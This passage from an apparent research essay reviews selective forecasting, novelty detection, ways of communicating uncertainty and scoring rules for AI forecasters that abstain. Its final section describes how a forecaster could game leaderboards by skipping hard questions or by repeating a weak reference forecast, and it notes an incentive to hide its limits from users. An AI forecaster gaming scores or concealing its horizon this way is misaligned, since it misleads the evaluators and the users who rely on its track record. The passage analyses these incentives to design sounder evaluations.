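Stradiotti and colleagues tested these rules on 24 datasets, with 380 to 38,400 series each and between 6 and 50 steps to forecast. A small neural network made the forecasts and estimated its own squared error at each step. At coverages from 70% to 95%, their full-abstention method had a lower selective risk than three existing methods on 22 of the 24 datasets. On average, it reduced the risk by 14% compared with two of the methods and 19% compared with the third. Partial abstention lowered the risk by a further 7%, and interval abstention by 2% more. The last gain is small because uncertainty usually grows with lead time, so the best stretch to forecast usually starts at the first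 step.

Stopping every series at the same step came last of the four approaches at every level of coverage. On this evidence, an AI forecaster would do better to choose a stopping point for each question than to announce a single horizon, such as "I forecast up to three years ahead".

The method must learn the expected loss at each step from many similar series with known outcomes, which no AI forecaster has for lead times of several years. The test series also came from the same collections as the training series. Stradiotti and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles only cases that are hard to predict because of noise, and they leave unfamiliar cases to future work.

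### Noisy cases and unfamiliar ones

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain, which it calls ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. A close election is ambiguous because the forecaster has seen many like it and knows they can go either way. Inflation after a central bank drops its target is novel if the forecaster has little or no data from such periods.

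A selector based on the forecaster's own uncertainty can withhold a forecast on the close election, but it may issue a bad one on inflation. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that inflation will exceed 3% next year. If that probability were right, its expected Brier score would be about 0.05. But the central bank has changed its policy and the true chance is 60%, so the expected score is 0.54, more than eleven times as high. A selector that withholds forecasts with an expected score above 0.16 would use the 0.05 estimate and issue this forecast. It would also withhold a 50% forecast for a fair coin, which nobody could improve.

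*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about prediction intervals: a wide interval need not mean a large error, and a model can give narrow intervals in a regime where its forecasts are systematically wrong. The paper's selector therefore ignores the forecast and uses the shape of the recent data, such as trend and seasonality, to predict how large the next error will be compared with other errors on the same series.

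On the collection of economic and business series that the selector had learned from, its predicted ranking of errors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.90 with the actual ranking. On a different collection the correlation was lower, though the selector still beat most of its rivals. Retraining it on 30% of the forecasts from the new collection recovered much of the loss. But retraining requires outcomes from the new conditions, which a forecaster doesn't have just after a regime change. Also, if a change makes every forecast for a series bad, a selector that only ranks them will still issue the least bad one.

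*Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting* (Xie and Alsinglawi, 2026) describes a check for forecasts that are plausible one at a time but don't fit together, such as a surge in electricity demand during a week of mild weather. The check can be made before outcomes are known, but its results were uneven. On one dataset at 50% coverage, it gave 25% less error than judging each forecast as a whole when one model made the forecasts, and 33% more when another did. When Xie and Alsinglawi set thresholds on one part of the data and applied them to a later part, the selectors sometimes rejected every forecast.

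### What theory says about detecting novelty

A general detector that flagged any unfamiliar question would help, but *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that no such detector can exist without assumptions about what the unfamiliar cases look like. In the paper's setup, the detector is given examples of familiar cases only, then has to separate familiar from unfamiliar cases in a mixture.

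Learning to detect unfamiliar cases can be provably impossible, even if no unfamiliar case ever looks exactly like a familiar one. However many examples a detector has seen, infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar still fit them. Detection becomes possible under extra assumptions, for instance that unfamiliar cases are always at least some fixed distance from familiar ones. Suppose a detector has seen familiar inflation rates of 1.8%, 2.0% and 2.3%. If it can assume that unfamiliar rates are always more than one percentage point away from familiar ones, it can safely treat 2.1% as familiar. Without that assumption, 2.1% might be unfamiliar.

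Even then, nobody can say in advance how many examples the detector will need, unless the familiar cases also lie within a limited range. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) prove further impossibility results but note that some of the conditions they rely on may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri likewise suggest that existing detectors may work reasonably well because real data are easier to handle than the worst case.

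Detecting unfamiliar cases is harder in forecasting because a question that looks ordinary can still have an unusual outcome, which a novelty detector can miss. In the simulated epidemics that the language models overshot, 60 days of rising cases looked the same whether or not an intervention was coming. No detector can perfectly separate familiar cases from unfamiliar ones when the two can look identical.

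### Signals a language model can use

A language model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to get. Another is disagreement between its answers when it is asked the same question several times. Zhang and colleagues compared such signals on factual questions. When they withheld answers to which the model assigned low probability, about 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. When they sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning and withheld the questions where the groups were most spread out, the figure rose to about 85%. They also found that training a model to answer more accurately often weakened its confidence signals. Agreement between samples is weaker evidence in forecasting, because a model that has missed a regime change may give the same wrong forecast every time.

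Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, tune one model in several slightly different ways and use the range of probabilities these versions give each answer. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every other answer. Otherwise it returns all the answers still in contention. When they corrupted the background text for multiple-choice questions, the system still committed to an answer 65–71% of the time, down from 87–92%.

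On a yes-or-no forecast, this rule only requires all the versions to be on the same side of 50%, so versions giving 51% and 99% would pass. And since the versions learn from the same data, they may all make similar confident forecasts based on conditions that no longer exist.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan et al., 2026) introduces the method closest to what an AI forecaster needs, a Beta-Bernoulli calibrator built for forecasting questions. A small language model takes the question and another model's probability, and outputs a distribution over probabilities. In the simplest form this is a Beta distribution, like those of the veteran and the newcomer with the coin, though the working version mixes five of them. The mean is the corrected forecast, and the variance measures doubt about it.

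The calibrator can't learn from outcomes alone how wide to make the distribution. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, so any outcome gives them the same score, although their standard deviations are 7 and 20 percentage points. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match human forecasts, using the spread of different people's forecasts for Metaculus questions and the spread of the market price over time for Polymarket questions.

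The calibrator was trained on 7,824 questions and tested on 1,614 later ones. With Claude Sonnet 4 supplying the original probabilities, it improved the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125, compared with 0.129 for Platt scaling. The forecasts were then ranked by different measures of uncertainty to check whether the Brier score rose with each. Stated confidence was a noisy guide to errors. Disagreement between samples worked better, but lost much of its value among the most uncertain forecasts. The calibrator's variance tracked errors consistently for every model tested, though this result is shown in graphs, without a correlation.

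Part of that success may follow from the formulas alone. The variance of a Beta distribution with mean μ is μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1), and the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast is μ(1 − μ). For a fixed α + β, both are largest when μ is 50%. A calibrator that had learned nothing about the strength of its evidence, and kept α + β the same for every question, would therefore still give its highest variances to the forecasts with the worst expected scores. A stricter test would check whether, among forecasts with similar means, such as those near 30%, the ones with higher variance were less accurate.

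Another problem is that the calibrator learned where people disagree and where prices move, which is different from how far ahead it can forecast. Forecasters can agree closely while knowing little, so a calibrator trained on their agreement could report a narrow distribution for inflation in 2036.

### Whether learned abstention carries over

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested whether a selector, which decides when a model should answer, still works on questions from a source it wasn't trained on. They trained it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to predict whether answers by the language model Qwen3-14B were correct. The system had to answer only when it was more than 65% sure, or 85% in a second condition. With that threshold as τ, a right answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong one lost τ, and abstaining earned nothing.

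Compared with a filter that used the model's own calibrated confidence, the selector raised coverage on new TriviaQA questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of wrong answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. When applied unchanged to another set, NQ-Open, it still beat the filter, but 43.0% of its answers were wrong. Its average score there was −0.012, slightly below the zero that a system would score by never answering.

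Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the selector still rated the correct one higher 79% of the time, compared with 85% on TriviaQA. But the threshold failed. On NQ-Open, answers rated above 65% were right only 54% of the time, and those rated above 85% were right 66% of the time. After people reviewed some of the automatic grading, the average score rose to −0.004, which is too close to zero to show that answering was worse than not answering and gives no evidence that it was better.

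Dai and colleagues had more success with their calibrator on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a platform it hadn't trained on. For one model, expected calibration error fell from 0.097 to 0.059, while Platt scaling raised it to 0.148. But the questions were similar to the training questions and from the same period, and the Brier score of 0.228 was only a little better than always forecasting 50%. The Kalshi results also cover only the corrected probabilities, so they don't show whether the variance still identified the bad forecasts.

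In these tests, a selector's ranking remains more reliable than its threshold when the data change. A forecaster should therefore keep the threshold separate from the model so that someone can reset it. Zhang and colleagues found abstention hard to adjust when it was trained into the model itself. They trained one such method with three different rewards for abstaining, and in eight of nine settings its coverage varied by less than five percentage points. A separate threshold is easy to change, but choosing the new value still requires outcomes from the new conditions.

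### Falling back on a base rate or a market

An AI forecaster with little confidence in its own forecast can also report one from another source. Lee and colleagues found that models with web search could beat prediction markets early on but lost to them near the close. They propose a gate that decides, for each question, whether to forecast directly, search and then forecast, or defer to the market price. The gate could also limit the number of searches. They leave building it to future work.

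The study's data suggest that a model should be cautious about contradicting a market price above 90% or below 10%. When Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed with the market by more than 20 percentage points, it was closer to the outcome in only 20% of cases in that price range, compared with 81% where the price was between 40% and 60%. These figures come from a few hundred forecasts on 150 markets, and nobody has yet tested the rule on new ones.

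Deferring to a market works only if one exists, and few people trade on events ten years away. Traders can also miss a regime change that the model missed. If the forecaster does defer, it should say that its number is a market price. Otherwise, a user who checks the forecast against the market would think that two independent sources agree.

*When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) presents a gate of this kind for ForecastBench questions. The gate chooses among the historical frequency of similar changes, a cautious forecast that leans on market prices, and a search-based forecast. The choice depends on features such as how much history is available, how far the market price is from neutral, and how much the evidence conflicts. One threshold keeps weak historical comparisons from controlling forecasts more than 400 days ahead.

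Wang set the gate's thresholds on questions from 2024 and tested them on 16 later sets. The gate's average Brier score was 0.1867, worse than the 0.1841 from using historical frequencies wherever they existed. When Wang reset the thresholds before each new set, using only questions that had already resolved, the score improved to 0.1839, which can't be distinguished from the score for historical frequencies. The fixed thresholds had gone out of date, as they had for Terven and colleagues. The experiment used fixed formulas in place of a language model's reasoning, so it doesn't show that historical frequencies would do as well against a current AI forecaster.

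### When silence is better than a labelled base rate

Most of the methods in this section were built for systems that name an answer or a single value. Such a system has to abstain in noisy cases because, unlike a probability, its output can't express doubt. A user who gets a forecast of 50% for a close election learns that the result could go either way, and can use the 50% to judge any odds offered on it. So noise alone is a poor reason for an AI forecaster to withhold a forecast. If it can no longer beat the base rate, but the process behind that rate hasn't changed, it should give the base rate and label it as such. Withholding makes more sense in unfamiliar conditions, which these methods handle worst.

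The case for withholding a forecast is narrow. Suppose a pension fund can pay $30 for a contract that pays $100 if inflation is above 3% in 2036, and the base rate is 35%. If the process behind that rate survives, the fund expects to gain $5 by buying. If the process has changed and the true chance is 10%, the fund expects to lose $20. Buying is worthwhile only if the process has more than an 80% chance of surviving. If it has a 2% chance of changing each month, its chance of surviving falls below 80% within a year.

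A forecaster that knew about the 10% would include it and report a lower probability. A forecaster can withhold a number if it has a specific reason to expect a change, such as a bill to abolish the inflation target, and no basis for estimating the probability after that change. If the fund can wait for the vote or ask a specialist, withholding the number may prompt it to do so. But if the offer expires today, the fund has to choose now and is better off with the 35% and a warning about the bill.

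A careful reader who saw the 35% with its warning would also wait. Withholding the forecast is better mainly when the warning won't reach whoever acts on the number, for example when a trading program reads the probability and discards the text. It is also better when the only available base rate is unusable even when clearly labeled, like the 0% for nuclear war.

Often the forecaster can withhold just part of the answer. Suppose a fund asks for inflation forecasts, but a bill that would take effect in 2029 leaves too little evidence to forecast inflation from then on. The forecaster can give a forecast for each year through 2028 and stop there, so the fund still has something to plan with.

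## How to word and display the limit

A forecaster that gives a labelled base rate, or stops partway through a series, still has to make clear to readers what it has done. Weather services, climate scientists, intelligence agencies and central banks have worked on this problem for decades, and each of their formats has caused some confusion.

### "Equal chances" on a weather map

The US Climate Prediction Center publishes maps of the temperature and rainfall it expects over three-month seasons. It divides past seasons into three equally common groups (above, near and below normal) and gives the chance that the coming season will fall into each. In August 2025, it gave parts of the Southwest a 60–70% chance of above-normal temperatures (Climate Prediction Center, 2025). It labeled the Northern Plains "equal chances", which means it expects each group to be about as likely as it was in the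 past.

This is a labelled base rate. Readers get a usable probability of one third for each group and learn that the forecaster has nothing to add, but they don't learn why. Meyer, of the University of Wisconsin–Green Bay, notes that the Center also issues "equal chances" when its forecasting tools contradict each other. If one tool points to a hot summer and another to a cold one, a normal summer may be the least likely of the three, but the map looks the same as if no tool had found anything.

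The map also doesn't show what "normal" is. In notes for the US National Weather Service, van den Dool (2012) describes the climatological distribution as "supposedly known to the user". A user who doesn't know it can't convert a one-third chance of "above normal" into degrees.

Some readers may take "equal chances" to mean that the season will be about average. WeatherNation's *Updated Winter Outlook from the Climate Prediction Center* warns against this, which suggests that forecasters expect the mistake but doesn't show how common it is. The maps in *Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, from IRI, a climate institute at Columbia University, separate the two meanings by using white for equal odds and grey where near-normal is the most likely category. Readers may also misread an AI forecaster's 50%. Surveys that ask for probabilities often get a surplus of answers at exactly 50%, probably because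 some people use the number to mean "I don't know". Those people may read a forecast of 50% the same way, so a forecaster that has evidence for 50% should mention it.

### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, uses two scales. Its likelihood terms stand for probability ranges, so "likely" means at least 66%. Its confidence terms, from "very low" to "very high", describe how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. A likelihood term normally implies high confidence unless the scientists say otherwise.

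When forecasters understand a process too poorly to say how likely an outcome is, they can describe the outcome without giving a likelihood. In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It added, with low confidence, that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. A coastal planner learns that the worse outcome is possible, but gets no probability to weigh against the cost of a higher sea wall. The planner may also read "low confidence" as "unlikely", when it means only that the evidence is weak.

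US intelligence agencies have a similar system. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that is better known as ICD 203, ties words to probabilities:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
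| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgment, but never in the same sentence as its likelihood. The directive requires them to state any assumption that an argument depends on, explain what follows if the assumption is wrong, and, where appropriate, name developments that would change the judgment. It also tells them not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. An AI forecaster near its horizon could follow most of these rules unchanged.

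The directive doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence. An internal paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019 and released five years later, describes the results. Agencies agreed on the three levels but not on the criteria for them. Senior readers were confused by sentences that combined likelihood with confidence, and the 2015 rule against such sentences didn't end the confusion. Analysts also appeared to choose "moderate" by default. (An earlier attempt, in 1976, used percentages for likelihood and letters for confidence in the sources. The Defense Intelligence Agency dropped it.)

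The paper's explanation is that the same factors, such as the quality of the sources, determine both likelihood and confidence. Its example of nonsense is a judgment that an invasion is "almost certainly" coming, in which the analysts have low confidence. Weak evidence usually can't justify an extreme probability, but a base rate sometimes can. Someone with no intelligence reports on a peaceful country can be nearly sure that nobody will invade it tomorrow, because invasions are rare.

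An AI forecaster should report something a reader can check instead of the three confidence levels. It could give the number of its forecasts that have resolved at that lead time or, as Lewis suggests, estimate how much the probability would change with more research.

### What a fan chart leaves outside

The Bank of England article *The Inflation Report projections* dates the Bank's first fan chart to February 1996. In the chart, the line of past inflation spreads into shaded bands that widen with lead time. The Bank's *Inflation Report fan charts* (2017) labels the range shown as the central 90% of the distribution. A Pearson economics blog quotes the Bank as saying that economic growth "in any particular quarter" should lie within the fan on 90 out of 100 occasions.

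The other 10% of the probability is outside the fan, and the chart doesn't show how far outside. Readers can also easily overlook the words "in any particular quarter". If misses were independent, a three-year forecast would have a 72% chance of at least one quarter outside the fan. In practice errors persist from one quarter to the next, so the chance is lower, but still above 10%.

The larger problem is that a fan's width may be based on errors from a calm period. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, compared the Bank's inflation forecasts with the outcomes. The average error three years ahead was 0.88 percentage points for 2014 to 2018 and 3.06 points for 2019 to 2023, when the largest miss was 8.5 points. A fan based on the 2014 to 2018 errors would have been far too narrow for the next five years.

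The Bank of England based its fan charts on a record of its own errors going back to 2004. Its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, then adjusted the width and tilt of the fan by judgment. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, found little or no explicit basis in data for these adjustments and concluded that they gave "a false sense of precision" (*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, 2024). He also found that the public took little notice of the charts. He recommended replacing them with a section on uncertainty that would include the Bank's past errors, a description of the risks in words and, where useful, alternative scenarios. The Bank committed to acting on all twelve of his recommendations (Bank of England, 2024).

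Readers may mistake the middle scenario for the forecast. In April 2026, when the conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices highly uncertain, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios, A, B and C, and no central forecast. *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by a member of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, later added the path that the Bank's usual method would have produced, which was between A and B. Anyone who took B as the Bank's best guess would have expected more inflation than that path showed. Scenarios without probabilities are also hard to prove wrong, because the forecaster has not committed to any of them.

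Alan Taylor defends the chart, arguing that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there". Coroneo also prefers to keep probabilities alongside scenarios, since the two answer different questions. That seems right for an AI forecaster too. A scenario can show how the forecast might fail, but a decision-maker also needs to know how likely that is. By July, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again included a central projection as well as scenarios.

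### What readers take from these formats

In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested fan charts and five other formats on 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. Each person saw five invented inflation forecasts, each in a different format, and could earn a bonus for correct answers. About 80% of the public could identify the most likely value, with little difference between formats, so showing the uncertainty didn't hide the central forecast.

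People found the uncertainty harder to read. The researchers asked how likely inflation was to fall within a given range. With a fan chart, about 50% of the public and 80% of the experts chose the right answer. About 42% of the public did so with a box-and-whisker plot or a set of dials, and 17% with a plain 99% range, although the researchers considered one of the wrong answers in that last case understandable.

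When the chart showed only a single line, the correct answer was that the probability could not be determined, but more than three quarters of the public gave one anyway, and half thought the line showed little uncertainty. When dots marked the forecasts of nine experts, many people also mistook agreement among the experts for certainty about the outcome. So if an AI forecaster leaves out its horizon, many readers will probably assume that it can forecast as far as the date in the question.

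Whether giving a range reduces trust in a forecaster depends on when researchers measure that trust. Rholes and Petersen (2020) ran a laboratory experiment in which participants' inflation forecasts affected a simulated economy. When the central bank added a probability distribution to its single-number forecast, participants made larger errors, were less sure of their own forecasts and found the bank's projections less credible.

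McMahon and colleagues followed people for longer in a second experiment with 1,600 participants. Each person made inflation forecasts, saw the central bank's forecast as either a line or a fan, and then learned the actual result, which included a random error. The researchers measured trust by how close people's own forecasts stayed to the bank's. At first, people who saw the line stayed slightly closer. After the bank's forecast missed, people moved away from it, especially when inflation had moved away from its target, but those who had seen a fan moved less. The fan also gave people a more realistic idea of the uncertainty.

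Giving a range therefore seems to reduce a forecaster's credibility slightly at first but prevent a larger loss later. On a ten-year question, a miss won't show for a decade, so a forecaster that cares only about how users react today has a reason to hide its limits.

Describing confidence in words adds another source of error. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of chatbots, cites earlier findings that people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean. Percentages helped people judge when to trust an AI, but some people found them hard to interpret or act on. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested how language models translate between probability words and numbers. Most models were consistent in both directions and ranked the words much as people do, but for a few the match was no better than chance. Asking for explanations made each model's answers more consistent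 but increased the differences between models, so two AI forecasters may mean different things by "unlikely".

More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people made decisions with help from a language model that displayed its uncertainty in different ways. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the model more, without making them better at finding its errors. A single rating for the whole answer made them less confident in their own final answers. When the display marked uncertainty for each relation in the answer, people checked fewer outside sources. A long, careful list of caveats could also lead readers to check less, by persuading them that the checking is already done.

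### A ten-year forecast written out

Here is how an AI forecaster could answer the question about US inflation in 2036. The count of past years is real, but the forecaster, its track record and its judgments about future policy are invented.

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will US consumer prices in December 2036 be more than 3.0% higher than a year earlier, according to the first figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics? If December has no 12-month figure, use the latest month of 2036 that has one. |
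| Probability | 30% |
| Reference | 27%. Inflation was above 3.0% in 8 of the 30 years from 1996 to 2025. The other 3 points allow for a change of policy. Current news plays no part. |
| End of skill | About two years ahead, at the end of 2028. This is an estimate, because my own record covers only six months. |
| What would void this | The Federal Reserve raises or drops its 2% target, or Congress takes away its control of interest rates. I give this a 15% chance by December 2036, and the 30% includes it. |
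| Ask again | Immediately if either happens. Otherwise after the Federal Reserve's next strategy review, due around 2030, and again from December 2034. |
| Latest evidence | 5 December 2026 |

The question needs a fallback because the 2025 government shutdown left a month without price data. The probability comes next, as one exact number, because a reader may read no further. The pension fund can use that number directly and would find that its $30 contract is worth about what it costs. The Bank for International Settlements' *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* warns that too much emphasis on uncertainty can hide what policymakers think, which is a good reason to keep the other items short.

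The reference includes its years because the rate depends heavily on which years are counted. Inflation has been above 3.0% in 3 of the 14 years (21%) since 2012, when the Federal Reserve formally adopted its target, but in more than half of the years since 1966. The 30-year window is a compromise that covers both long calm periods and the surge of 2021 to 2023. Even if every year were independent, 8 years out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 46%. A reader who prefers another window can substitute it.

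The two-year figure comes from central banking, since no AI forecaster has a record that long. Coroneo compared the Bank of England's inflation forecasts with a simple statistical rule that extrapolates from recent inflation. From 2019 to 2023, the Bank's average error one year ahead was 2.39 points, compared with 2.80 for the rule. At two years the errors were about equal, at 3.06 and 3.04. In the calmer years before 2019, the Bank was still much more accurate than the rule at two and even three years. Two years is a rough guess, because each period contains only 20 quarters, the country is different, and the rule is a different benchmark from a base rate. Readers can still use it to see that a question about 2028 might get a more informed answer than one about 2036.

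The conditions are public events that anyone can verify. They also have a probability, so readers don't have to wonder whether the 30% covers them, as they did with the 7% for the common cold. If policy changes, the forecaster assumes a 50% chance of inflation above 3%, roughly in line with the record since 1966. The calculation is

0.85 × 27% + 0.15 × 50% ≈ 30%

The 15% chance of a policy change has the least evidence behind it, but the forecast doesn't depend on it heavily. With a 5% chance the forecast would be 28%, and with a 40% chance it would be 36%.

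It makes sense to ask again when the answer could improve. The review around 2030 may settle whether the target survives, and in December 2034 the question will be two years from resolving, close enough that news should start to help. Asking every month until then would mostly produce the same 30% or, worse, small changes that could be mistaken for new information.

### An excuse for every miss

One objection is that a forecaster who lists conditions can never be wrong. If inflation is 6% in 2036, something on the list, or close enough to count, will have happened.

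Central banks show why people worry about this. UK inflation peaked in late 2022 far above the Bank of England's August 2021 forecast. Taylor cites the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), which attributes much of the error to energy prices and other global factors that differed from the forecast's assumptions. He thinks it strange to call that a failure, because nobody had predicted those changes. But a household that budgeted around the 2021 forecast needed to know what prices would do, and a forecast that was right apart from energy was little use to it.

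Some of the Bank's explanation can be tested, which makes it better than an excuse. Staff put the actual energy prices, exchange rates and other inputs into the models behind the 2021 forecast and measured how much of the error disappeared. For another part of the explanation, staff studied what had happened and estimated that global export prices had an unusually strong effect. Estimating an effect afterwards gives a forecaster much more room to explain away its mistakes.

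The ten-year report above leaves the forecaster less room for excuses than a bare 30% would. Its conditions are fixed in advance, so the forecaster can't blame a war or a drought afterwards. If a policy change voids the forecast, readers should stop relying on the 30%, but it still counts towards the forecaster's record because it already included the chance of such a change. The record will also show if the forecaster keeps giving such conditions a 15% chance and they occur half the time, although one event can void many forecasts at once.

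A vague condition on a forecast, such as "unless the economy changes fundamentally," could excuse almost any miss. A condition is specific enough if two people who disagree about the forecast would still agree on whether the condition had been met.

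## How tournaments and evaluations could score a stated horizon

Developers train and choose AI forecasters by their scores, so few forecasters will mark their horizon if doing so lowers their scores. Current tests treat a missing forecast in very different ways, and none of those described below has a place for a forecaster to state how far ahead it can see.

### What silence scores today

Karger and colleagues require language models in ForecastBench to answer every question, and they treat a missing forecast as the model's error. The rules in their 2024 paper replace a missing forecast with 50% on data-series questions, and with the crowd's forecast on the due date on market questions. They concede that the market rule may look too generous, but they didn't want anyone to gain an advantage by scraping the market websites. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's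 data, describes a stricter practice, in which a model needs forecasts for 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard and missing forecasts count as 50%.

The original market rule encouraged forecasters to leave questions blank. By Dominus's count, 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market price on the due date, so they would have scored better under that rule by leaving the market questions blank. The 50% rule discourages blanks. If a forecaster knows only that the base rate is 35%, leaving the question blank would make its expected Brier score 0.0225 worse than forecasting the base rate.

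A skipped question on Metaculus scores zero, according to the site's *Scores FAQ*. Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score (the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened) and the other entrants' log scores. Zero is therefore an average result, and a bot should skip a question only if it expects to do worse than its rivals, which has little to do with its horizon. For example, a bot that gave a plain base rate on a ten-year question would earn points if every rival was overconfident.

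Metaculus adds up the Peer scores instead of averaging them, which favours bots that answer every question. In the Spring 2026 tournament, a bot called futuresearch answered 51 of the 297 questions and winstonBot answered 137. Both had averages high enough for the top five, but they finished 41st and 21st. Metaculus reasonably explains that a high average on a few questions may be luck, but the rule treats a bot that ran out of money the same as one that skipped questions because it had nothing to add.

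Research papers disagree even more about how to treat missing or unusable answers. In the backtest by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some questions, mostly political ones, and each model's score covers only the questions it answered. Ye and colleagues used two question sets, Forecast-Dojo and FutureX, with opposite rules for unusable answers.

| Test | What a missing or unusable forecast scores |
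|---|---|
| ForecastBench, market questions (2024 rules) | The same as the crowd's forecast |
| ForecastBench, data-series questions | The same as 50% |
| Metaculus tournaments | Zero, an average result |
| Backtest by Wang and colleagues | Nothing; the question drops out |
| Forecast-Dojo | The worst possible score |
| FutureX, Brier score | Nothing; the question drops out |

The rule for scoring silence could matter a great deal. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench and tested five models on 300 questions from the Kalshi exchange. Only one model scored better than a forecast of base rates. If silence had earned the base rate's score, the other four would have scored at least as well by not answering any of the questions.

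Some instructions don't allow a model to decline to forecast. The training prompt in Ye and colleagues' paper includes the instruction "You must commit. 'Uncertain' is not an answer". The model has to express doubt through its probabilities, and the program that reads its answers accepts only numbers. Metaculus also tells its own bots to end with a probability between 0 and 100. Requiring a probability follows the Bayesian position and is reasonable for short-range questions. But half of the forecasts in Ye and colleagues' training set were for events closing within about eight days. A model trained this way gets no practice in recognizing questions beyond its reach, and no reward for doing so.

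### Two ways to pay for silence

The simplest way to allow abstention is to give it a fixed penalty, as under Chow's rule. A forecaster that honestly reports a probability of q expects a Brier score of q(1 − q). If the penalty for abstaining is 0.16, it should abstain whenever q is between 20% and 80%, where q(1 − q) exceeds 0.16.

This hides the wrong forecasts, because q(1 − q) measures how open the outcome is, not how much the forecaster knows. Someone who has studied an election for months and puts it at 50% has to withhold that forecast, while someone who knows only that an event happens in 5% of years can give theirs, with an expected score of 0.0475. Changing the penalty moves the two limits of the silent range but doesn't solve the problem. The range disappears at 0.25, which is the penalty ForecastBench applies when it replaces a missing forecast with 50%.

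The alternative is to score each forecast against a reference r, such as a base rate, and charge a fee k for issuing it. Silence pays zero, and a forecast pays

(r − x)² − (p − x)² − k

where p is the forecaster's report, x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and higher is now better. The first two terms are the forecaster's gain over the reference, so in expectation the payment comes to

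expected payment = (r − q)² − (p − q)² − k

The forecaster's best report is still its belief, p = q, which has an expected score of (r − q)² − k. It should therefore stay silent when (r − q)² is below k. If k = 0.01, it should stay silent when its belief is within ten percentage points of the reference.

| Case | Belief | Reference | Penalty of 0.16 | Fee of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close election that incumbents usually win | 50% | 70% | Silent | Forecast |
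| High inflation in 2036 | 30% | 27% | Silent | Silent |
| Rare event, base rate only | 5% | 5% | Forecast | Silent |
| Rare event with warning signs | 18% | 5% | Forecast | Forecast |

Under the second scheme, withholding a forecast means that the user should rely on the reference, and it improves the forecaster's score only when the forecaster has little to add. The forecaster would withhold a forecast for a fair coin, but the user would already have the 50% from the reference. The scheme needs only a probability and a decision about whether to issue it, so the proof that no continuous score can reward honest ranges does not apply.

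However, the scheme treats rare events badly. Raising a risk from 2% to 8% quadruples it, but the squared difference is only 0.0036, so the forecaster would stay silent. Log scores give such a change more weight, with an expected gain of 0.053 for moving from 2% to 8% and 0.020 for moving from 50% to 60%. Evaluators who care about unlikely disasters should use log scores or charge a lower fee when the reference is close to 0% or 100%.

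Credit for silence also makes sense only when the forecaster lacks the skill to beat the base rate. If the forecaster suspects that the process behind the base rate has changed but can't offer a better probability, staying silent leaves the user relying on a base rate that may be worthless. An evaluation could let the forecaster name the suspected change and give it a probability, which the Brier score can grade like any other yes-or-no forecast.

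### How forecasters could game the payments

If a leaderboard averages scores over only the questions a forecaster answers, the forecaster can improve its average by skipping hard ones. Suppose it expects a Brier score of 0.05 on 100 easy questions and 0.25 on 100 hard ones. Skipping the hard ones would improve its expected average from 0.15 to 0.05. Scoring each answer relative to a reference forecast and adding up the differences removes this incentive. A skipped question then contributes zero, so skipping helps only if the forecaster expected to score worse than the reference.

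A forecaster who only repeats the base rate can appear skilled if the reference forecast is weak. Metaculus also publishes a Baseline score, which compares yes-or-no forecasts with 50%. If evaluators used 50% as the reference for events that happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who always said 5% would gain an average of 0.2025 per question. A fee of 0.01 would be too small to deter this. The evaluator should therefore choose the reference and publish it before any forecasts arrive. For questions about recurring data releases, Wang and colleagues already set thresholds by a fixed rule that uses only values published before the forecast date. A similar rule could produce base rates.

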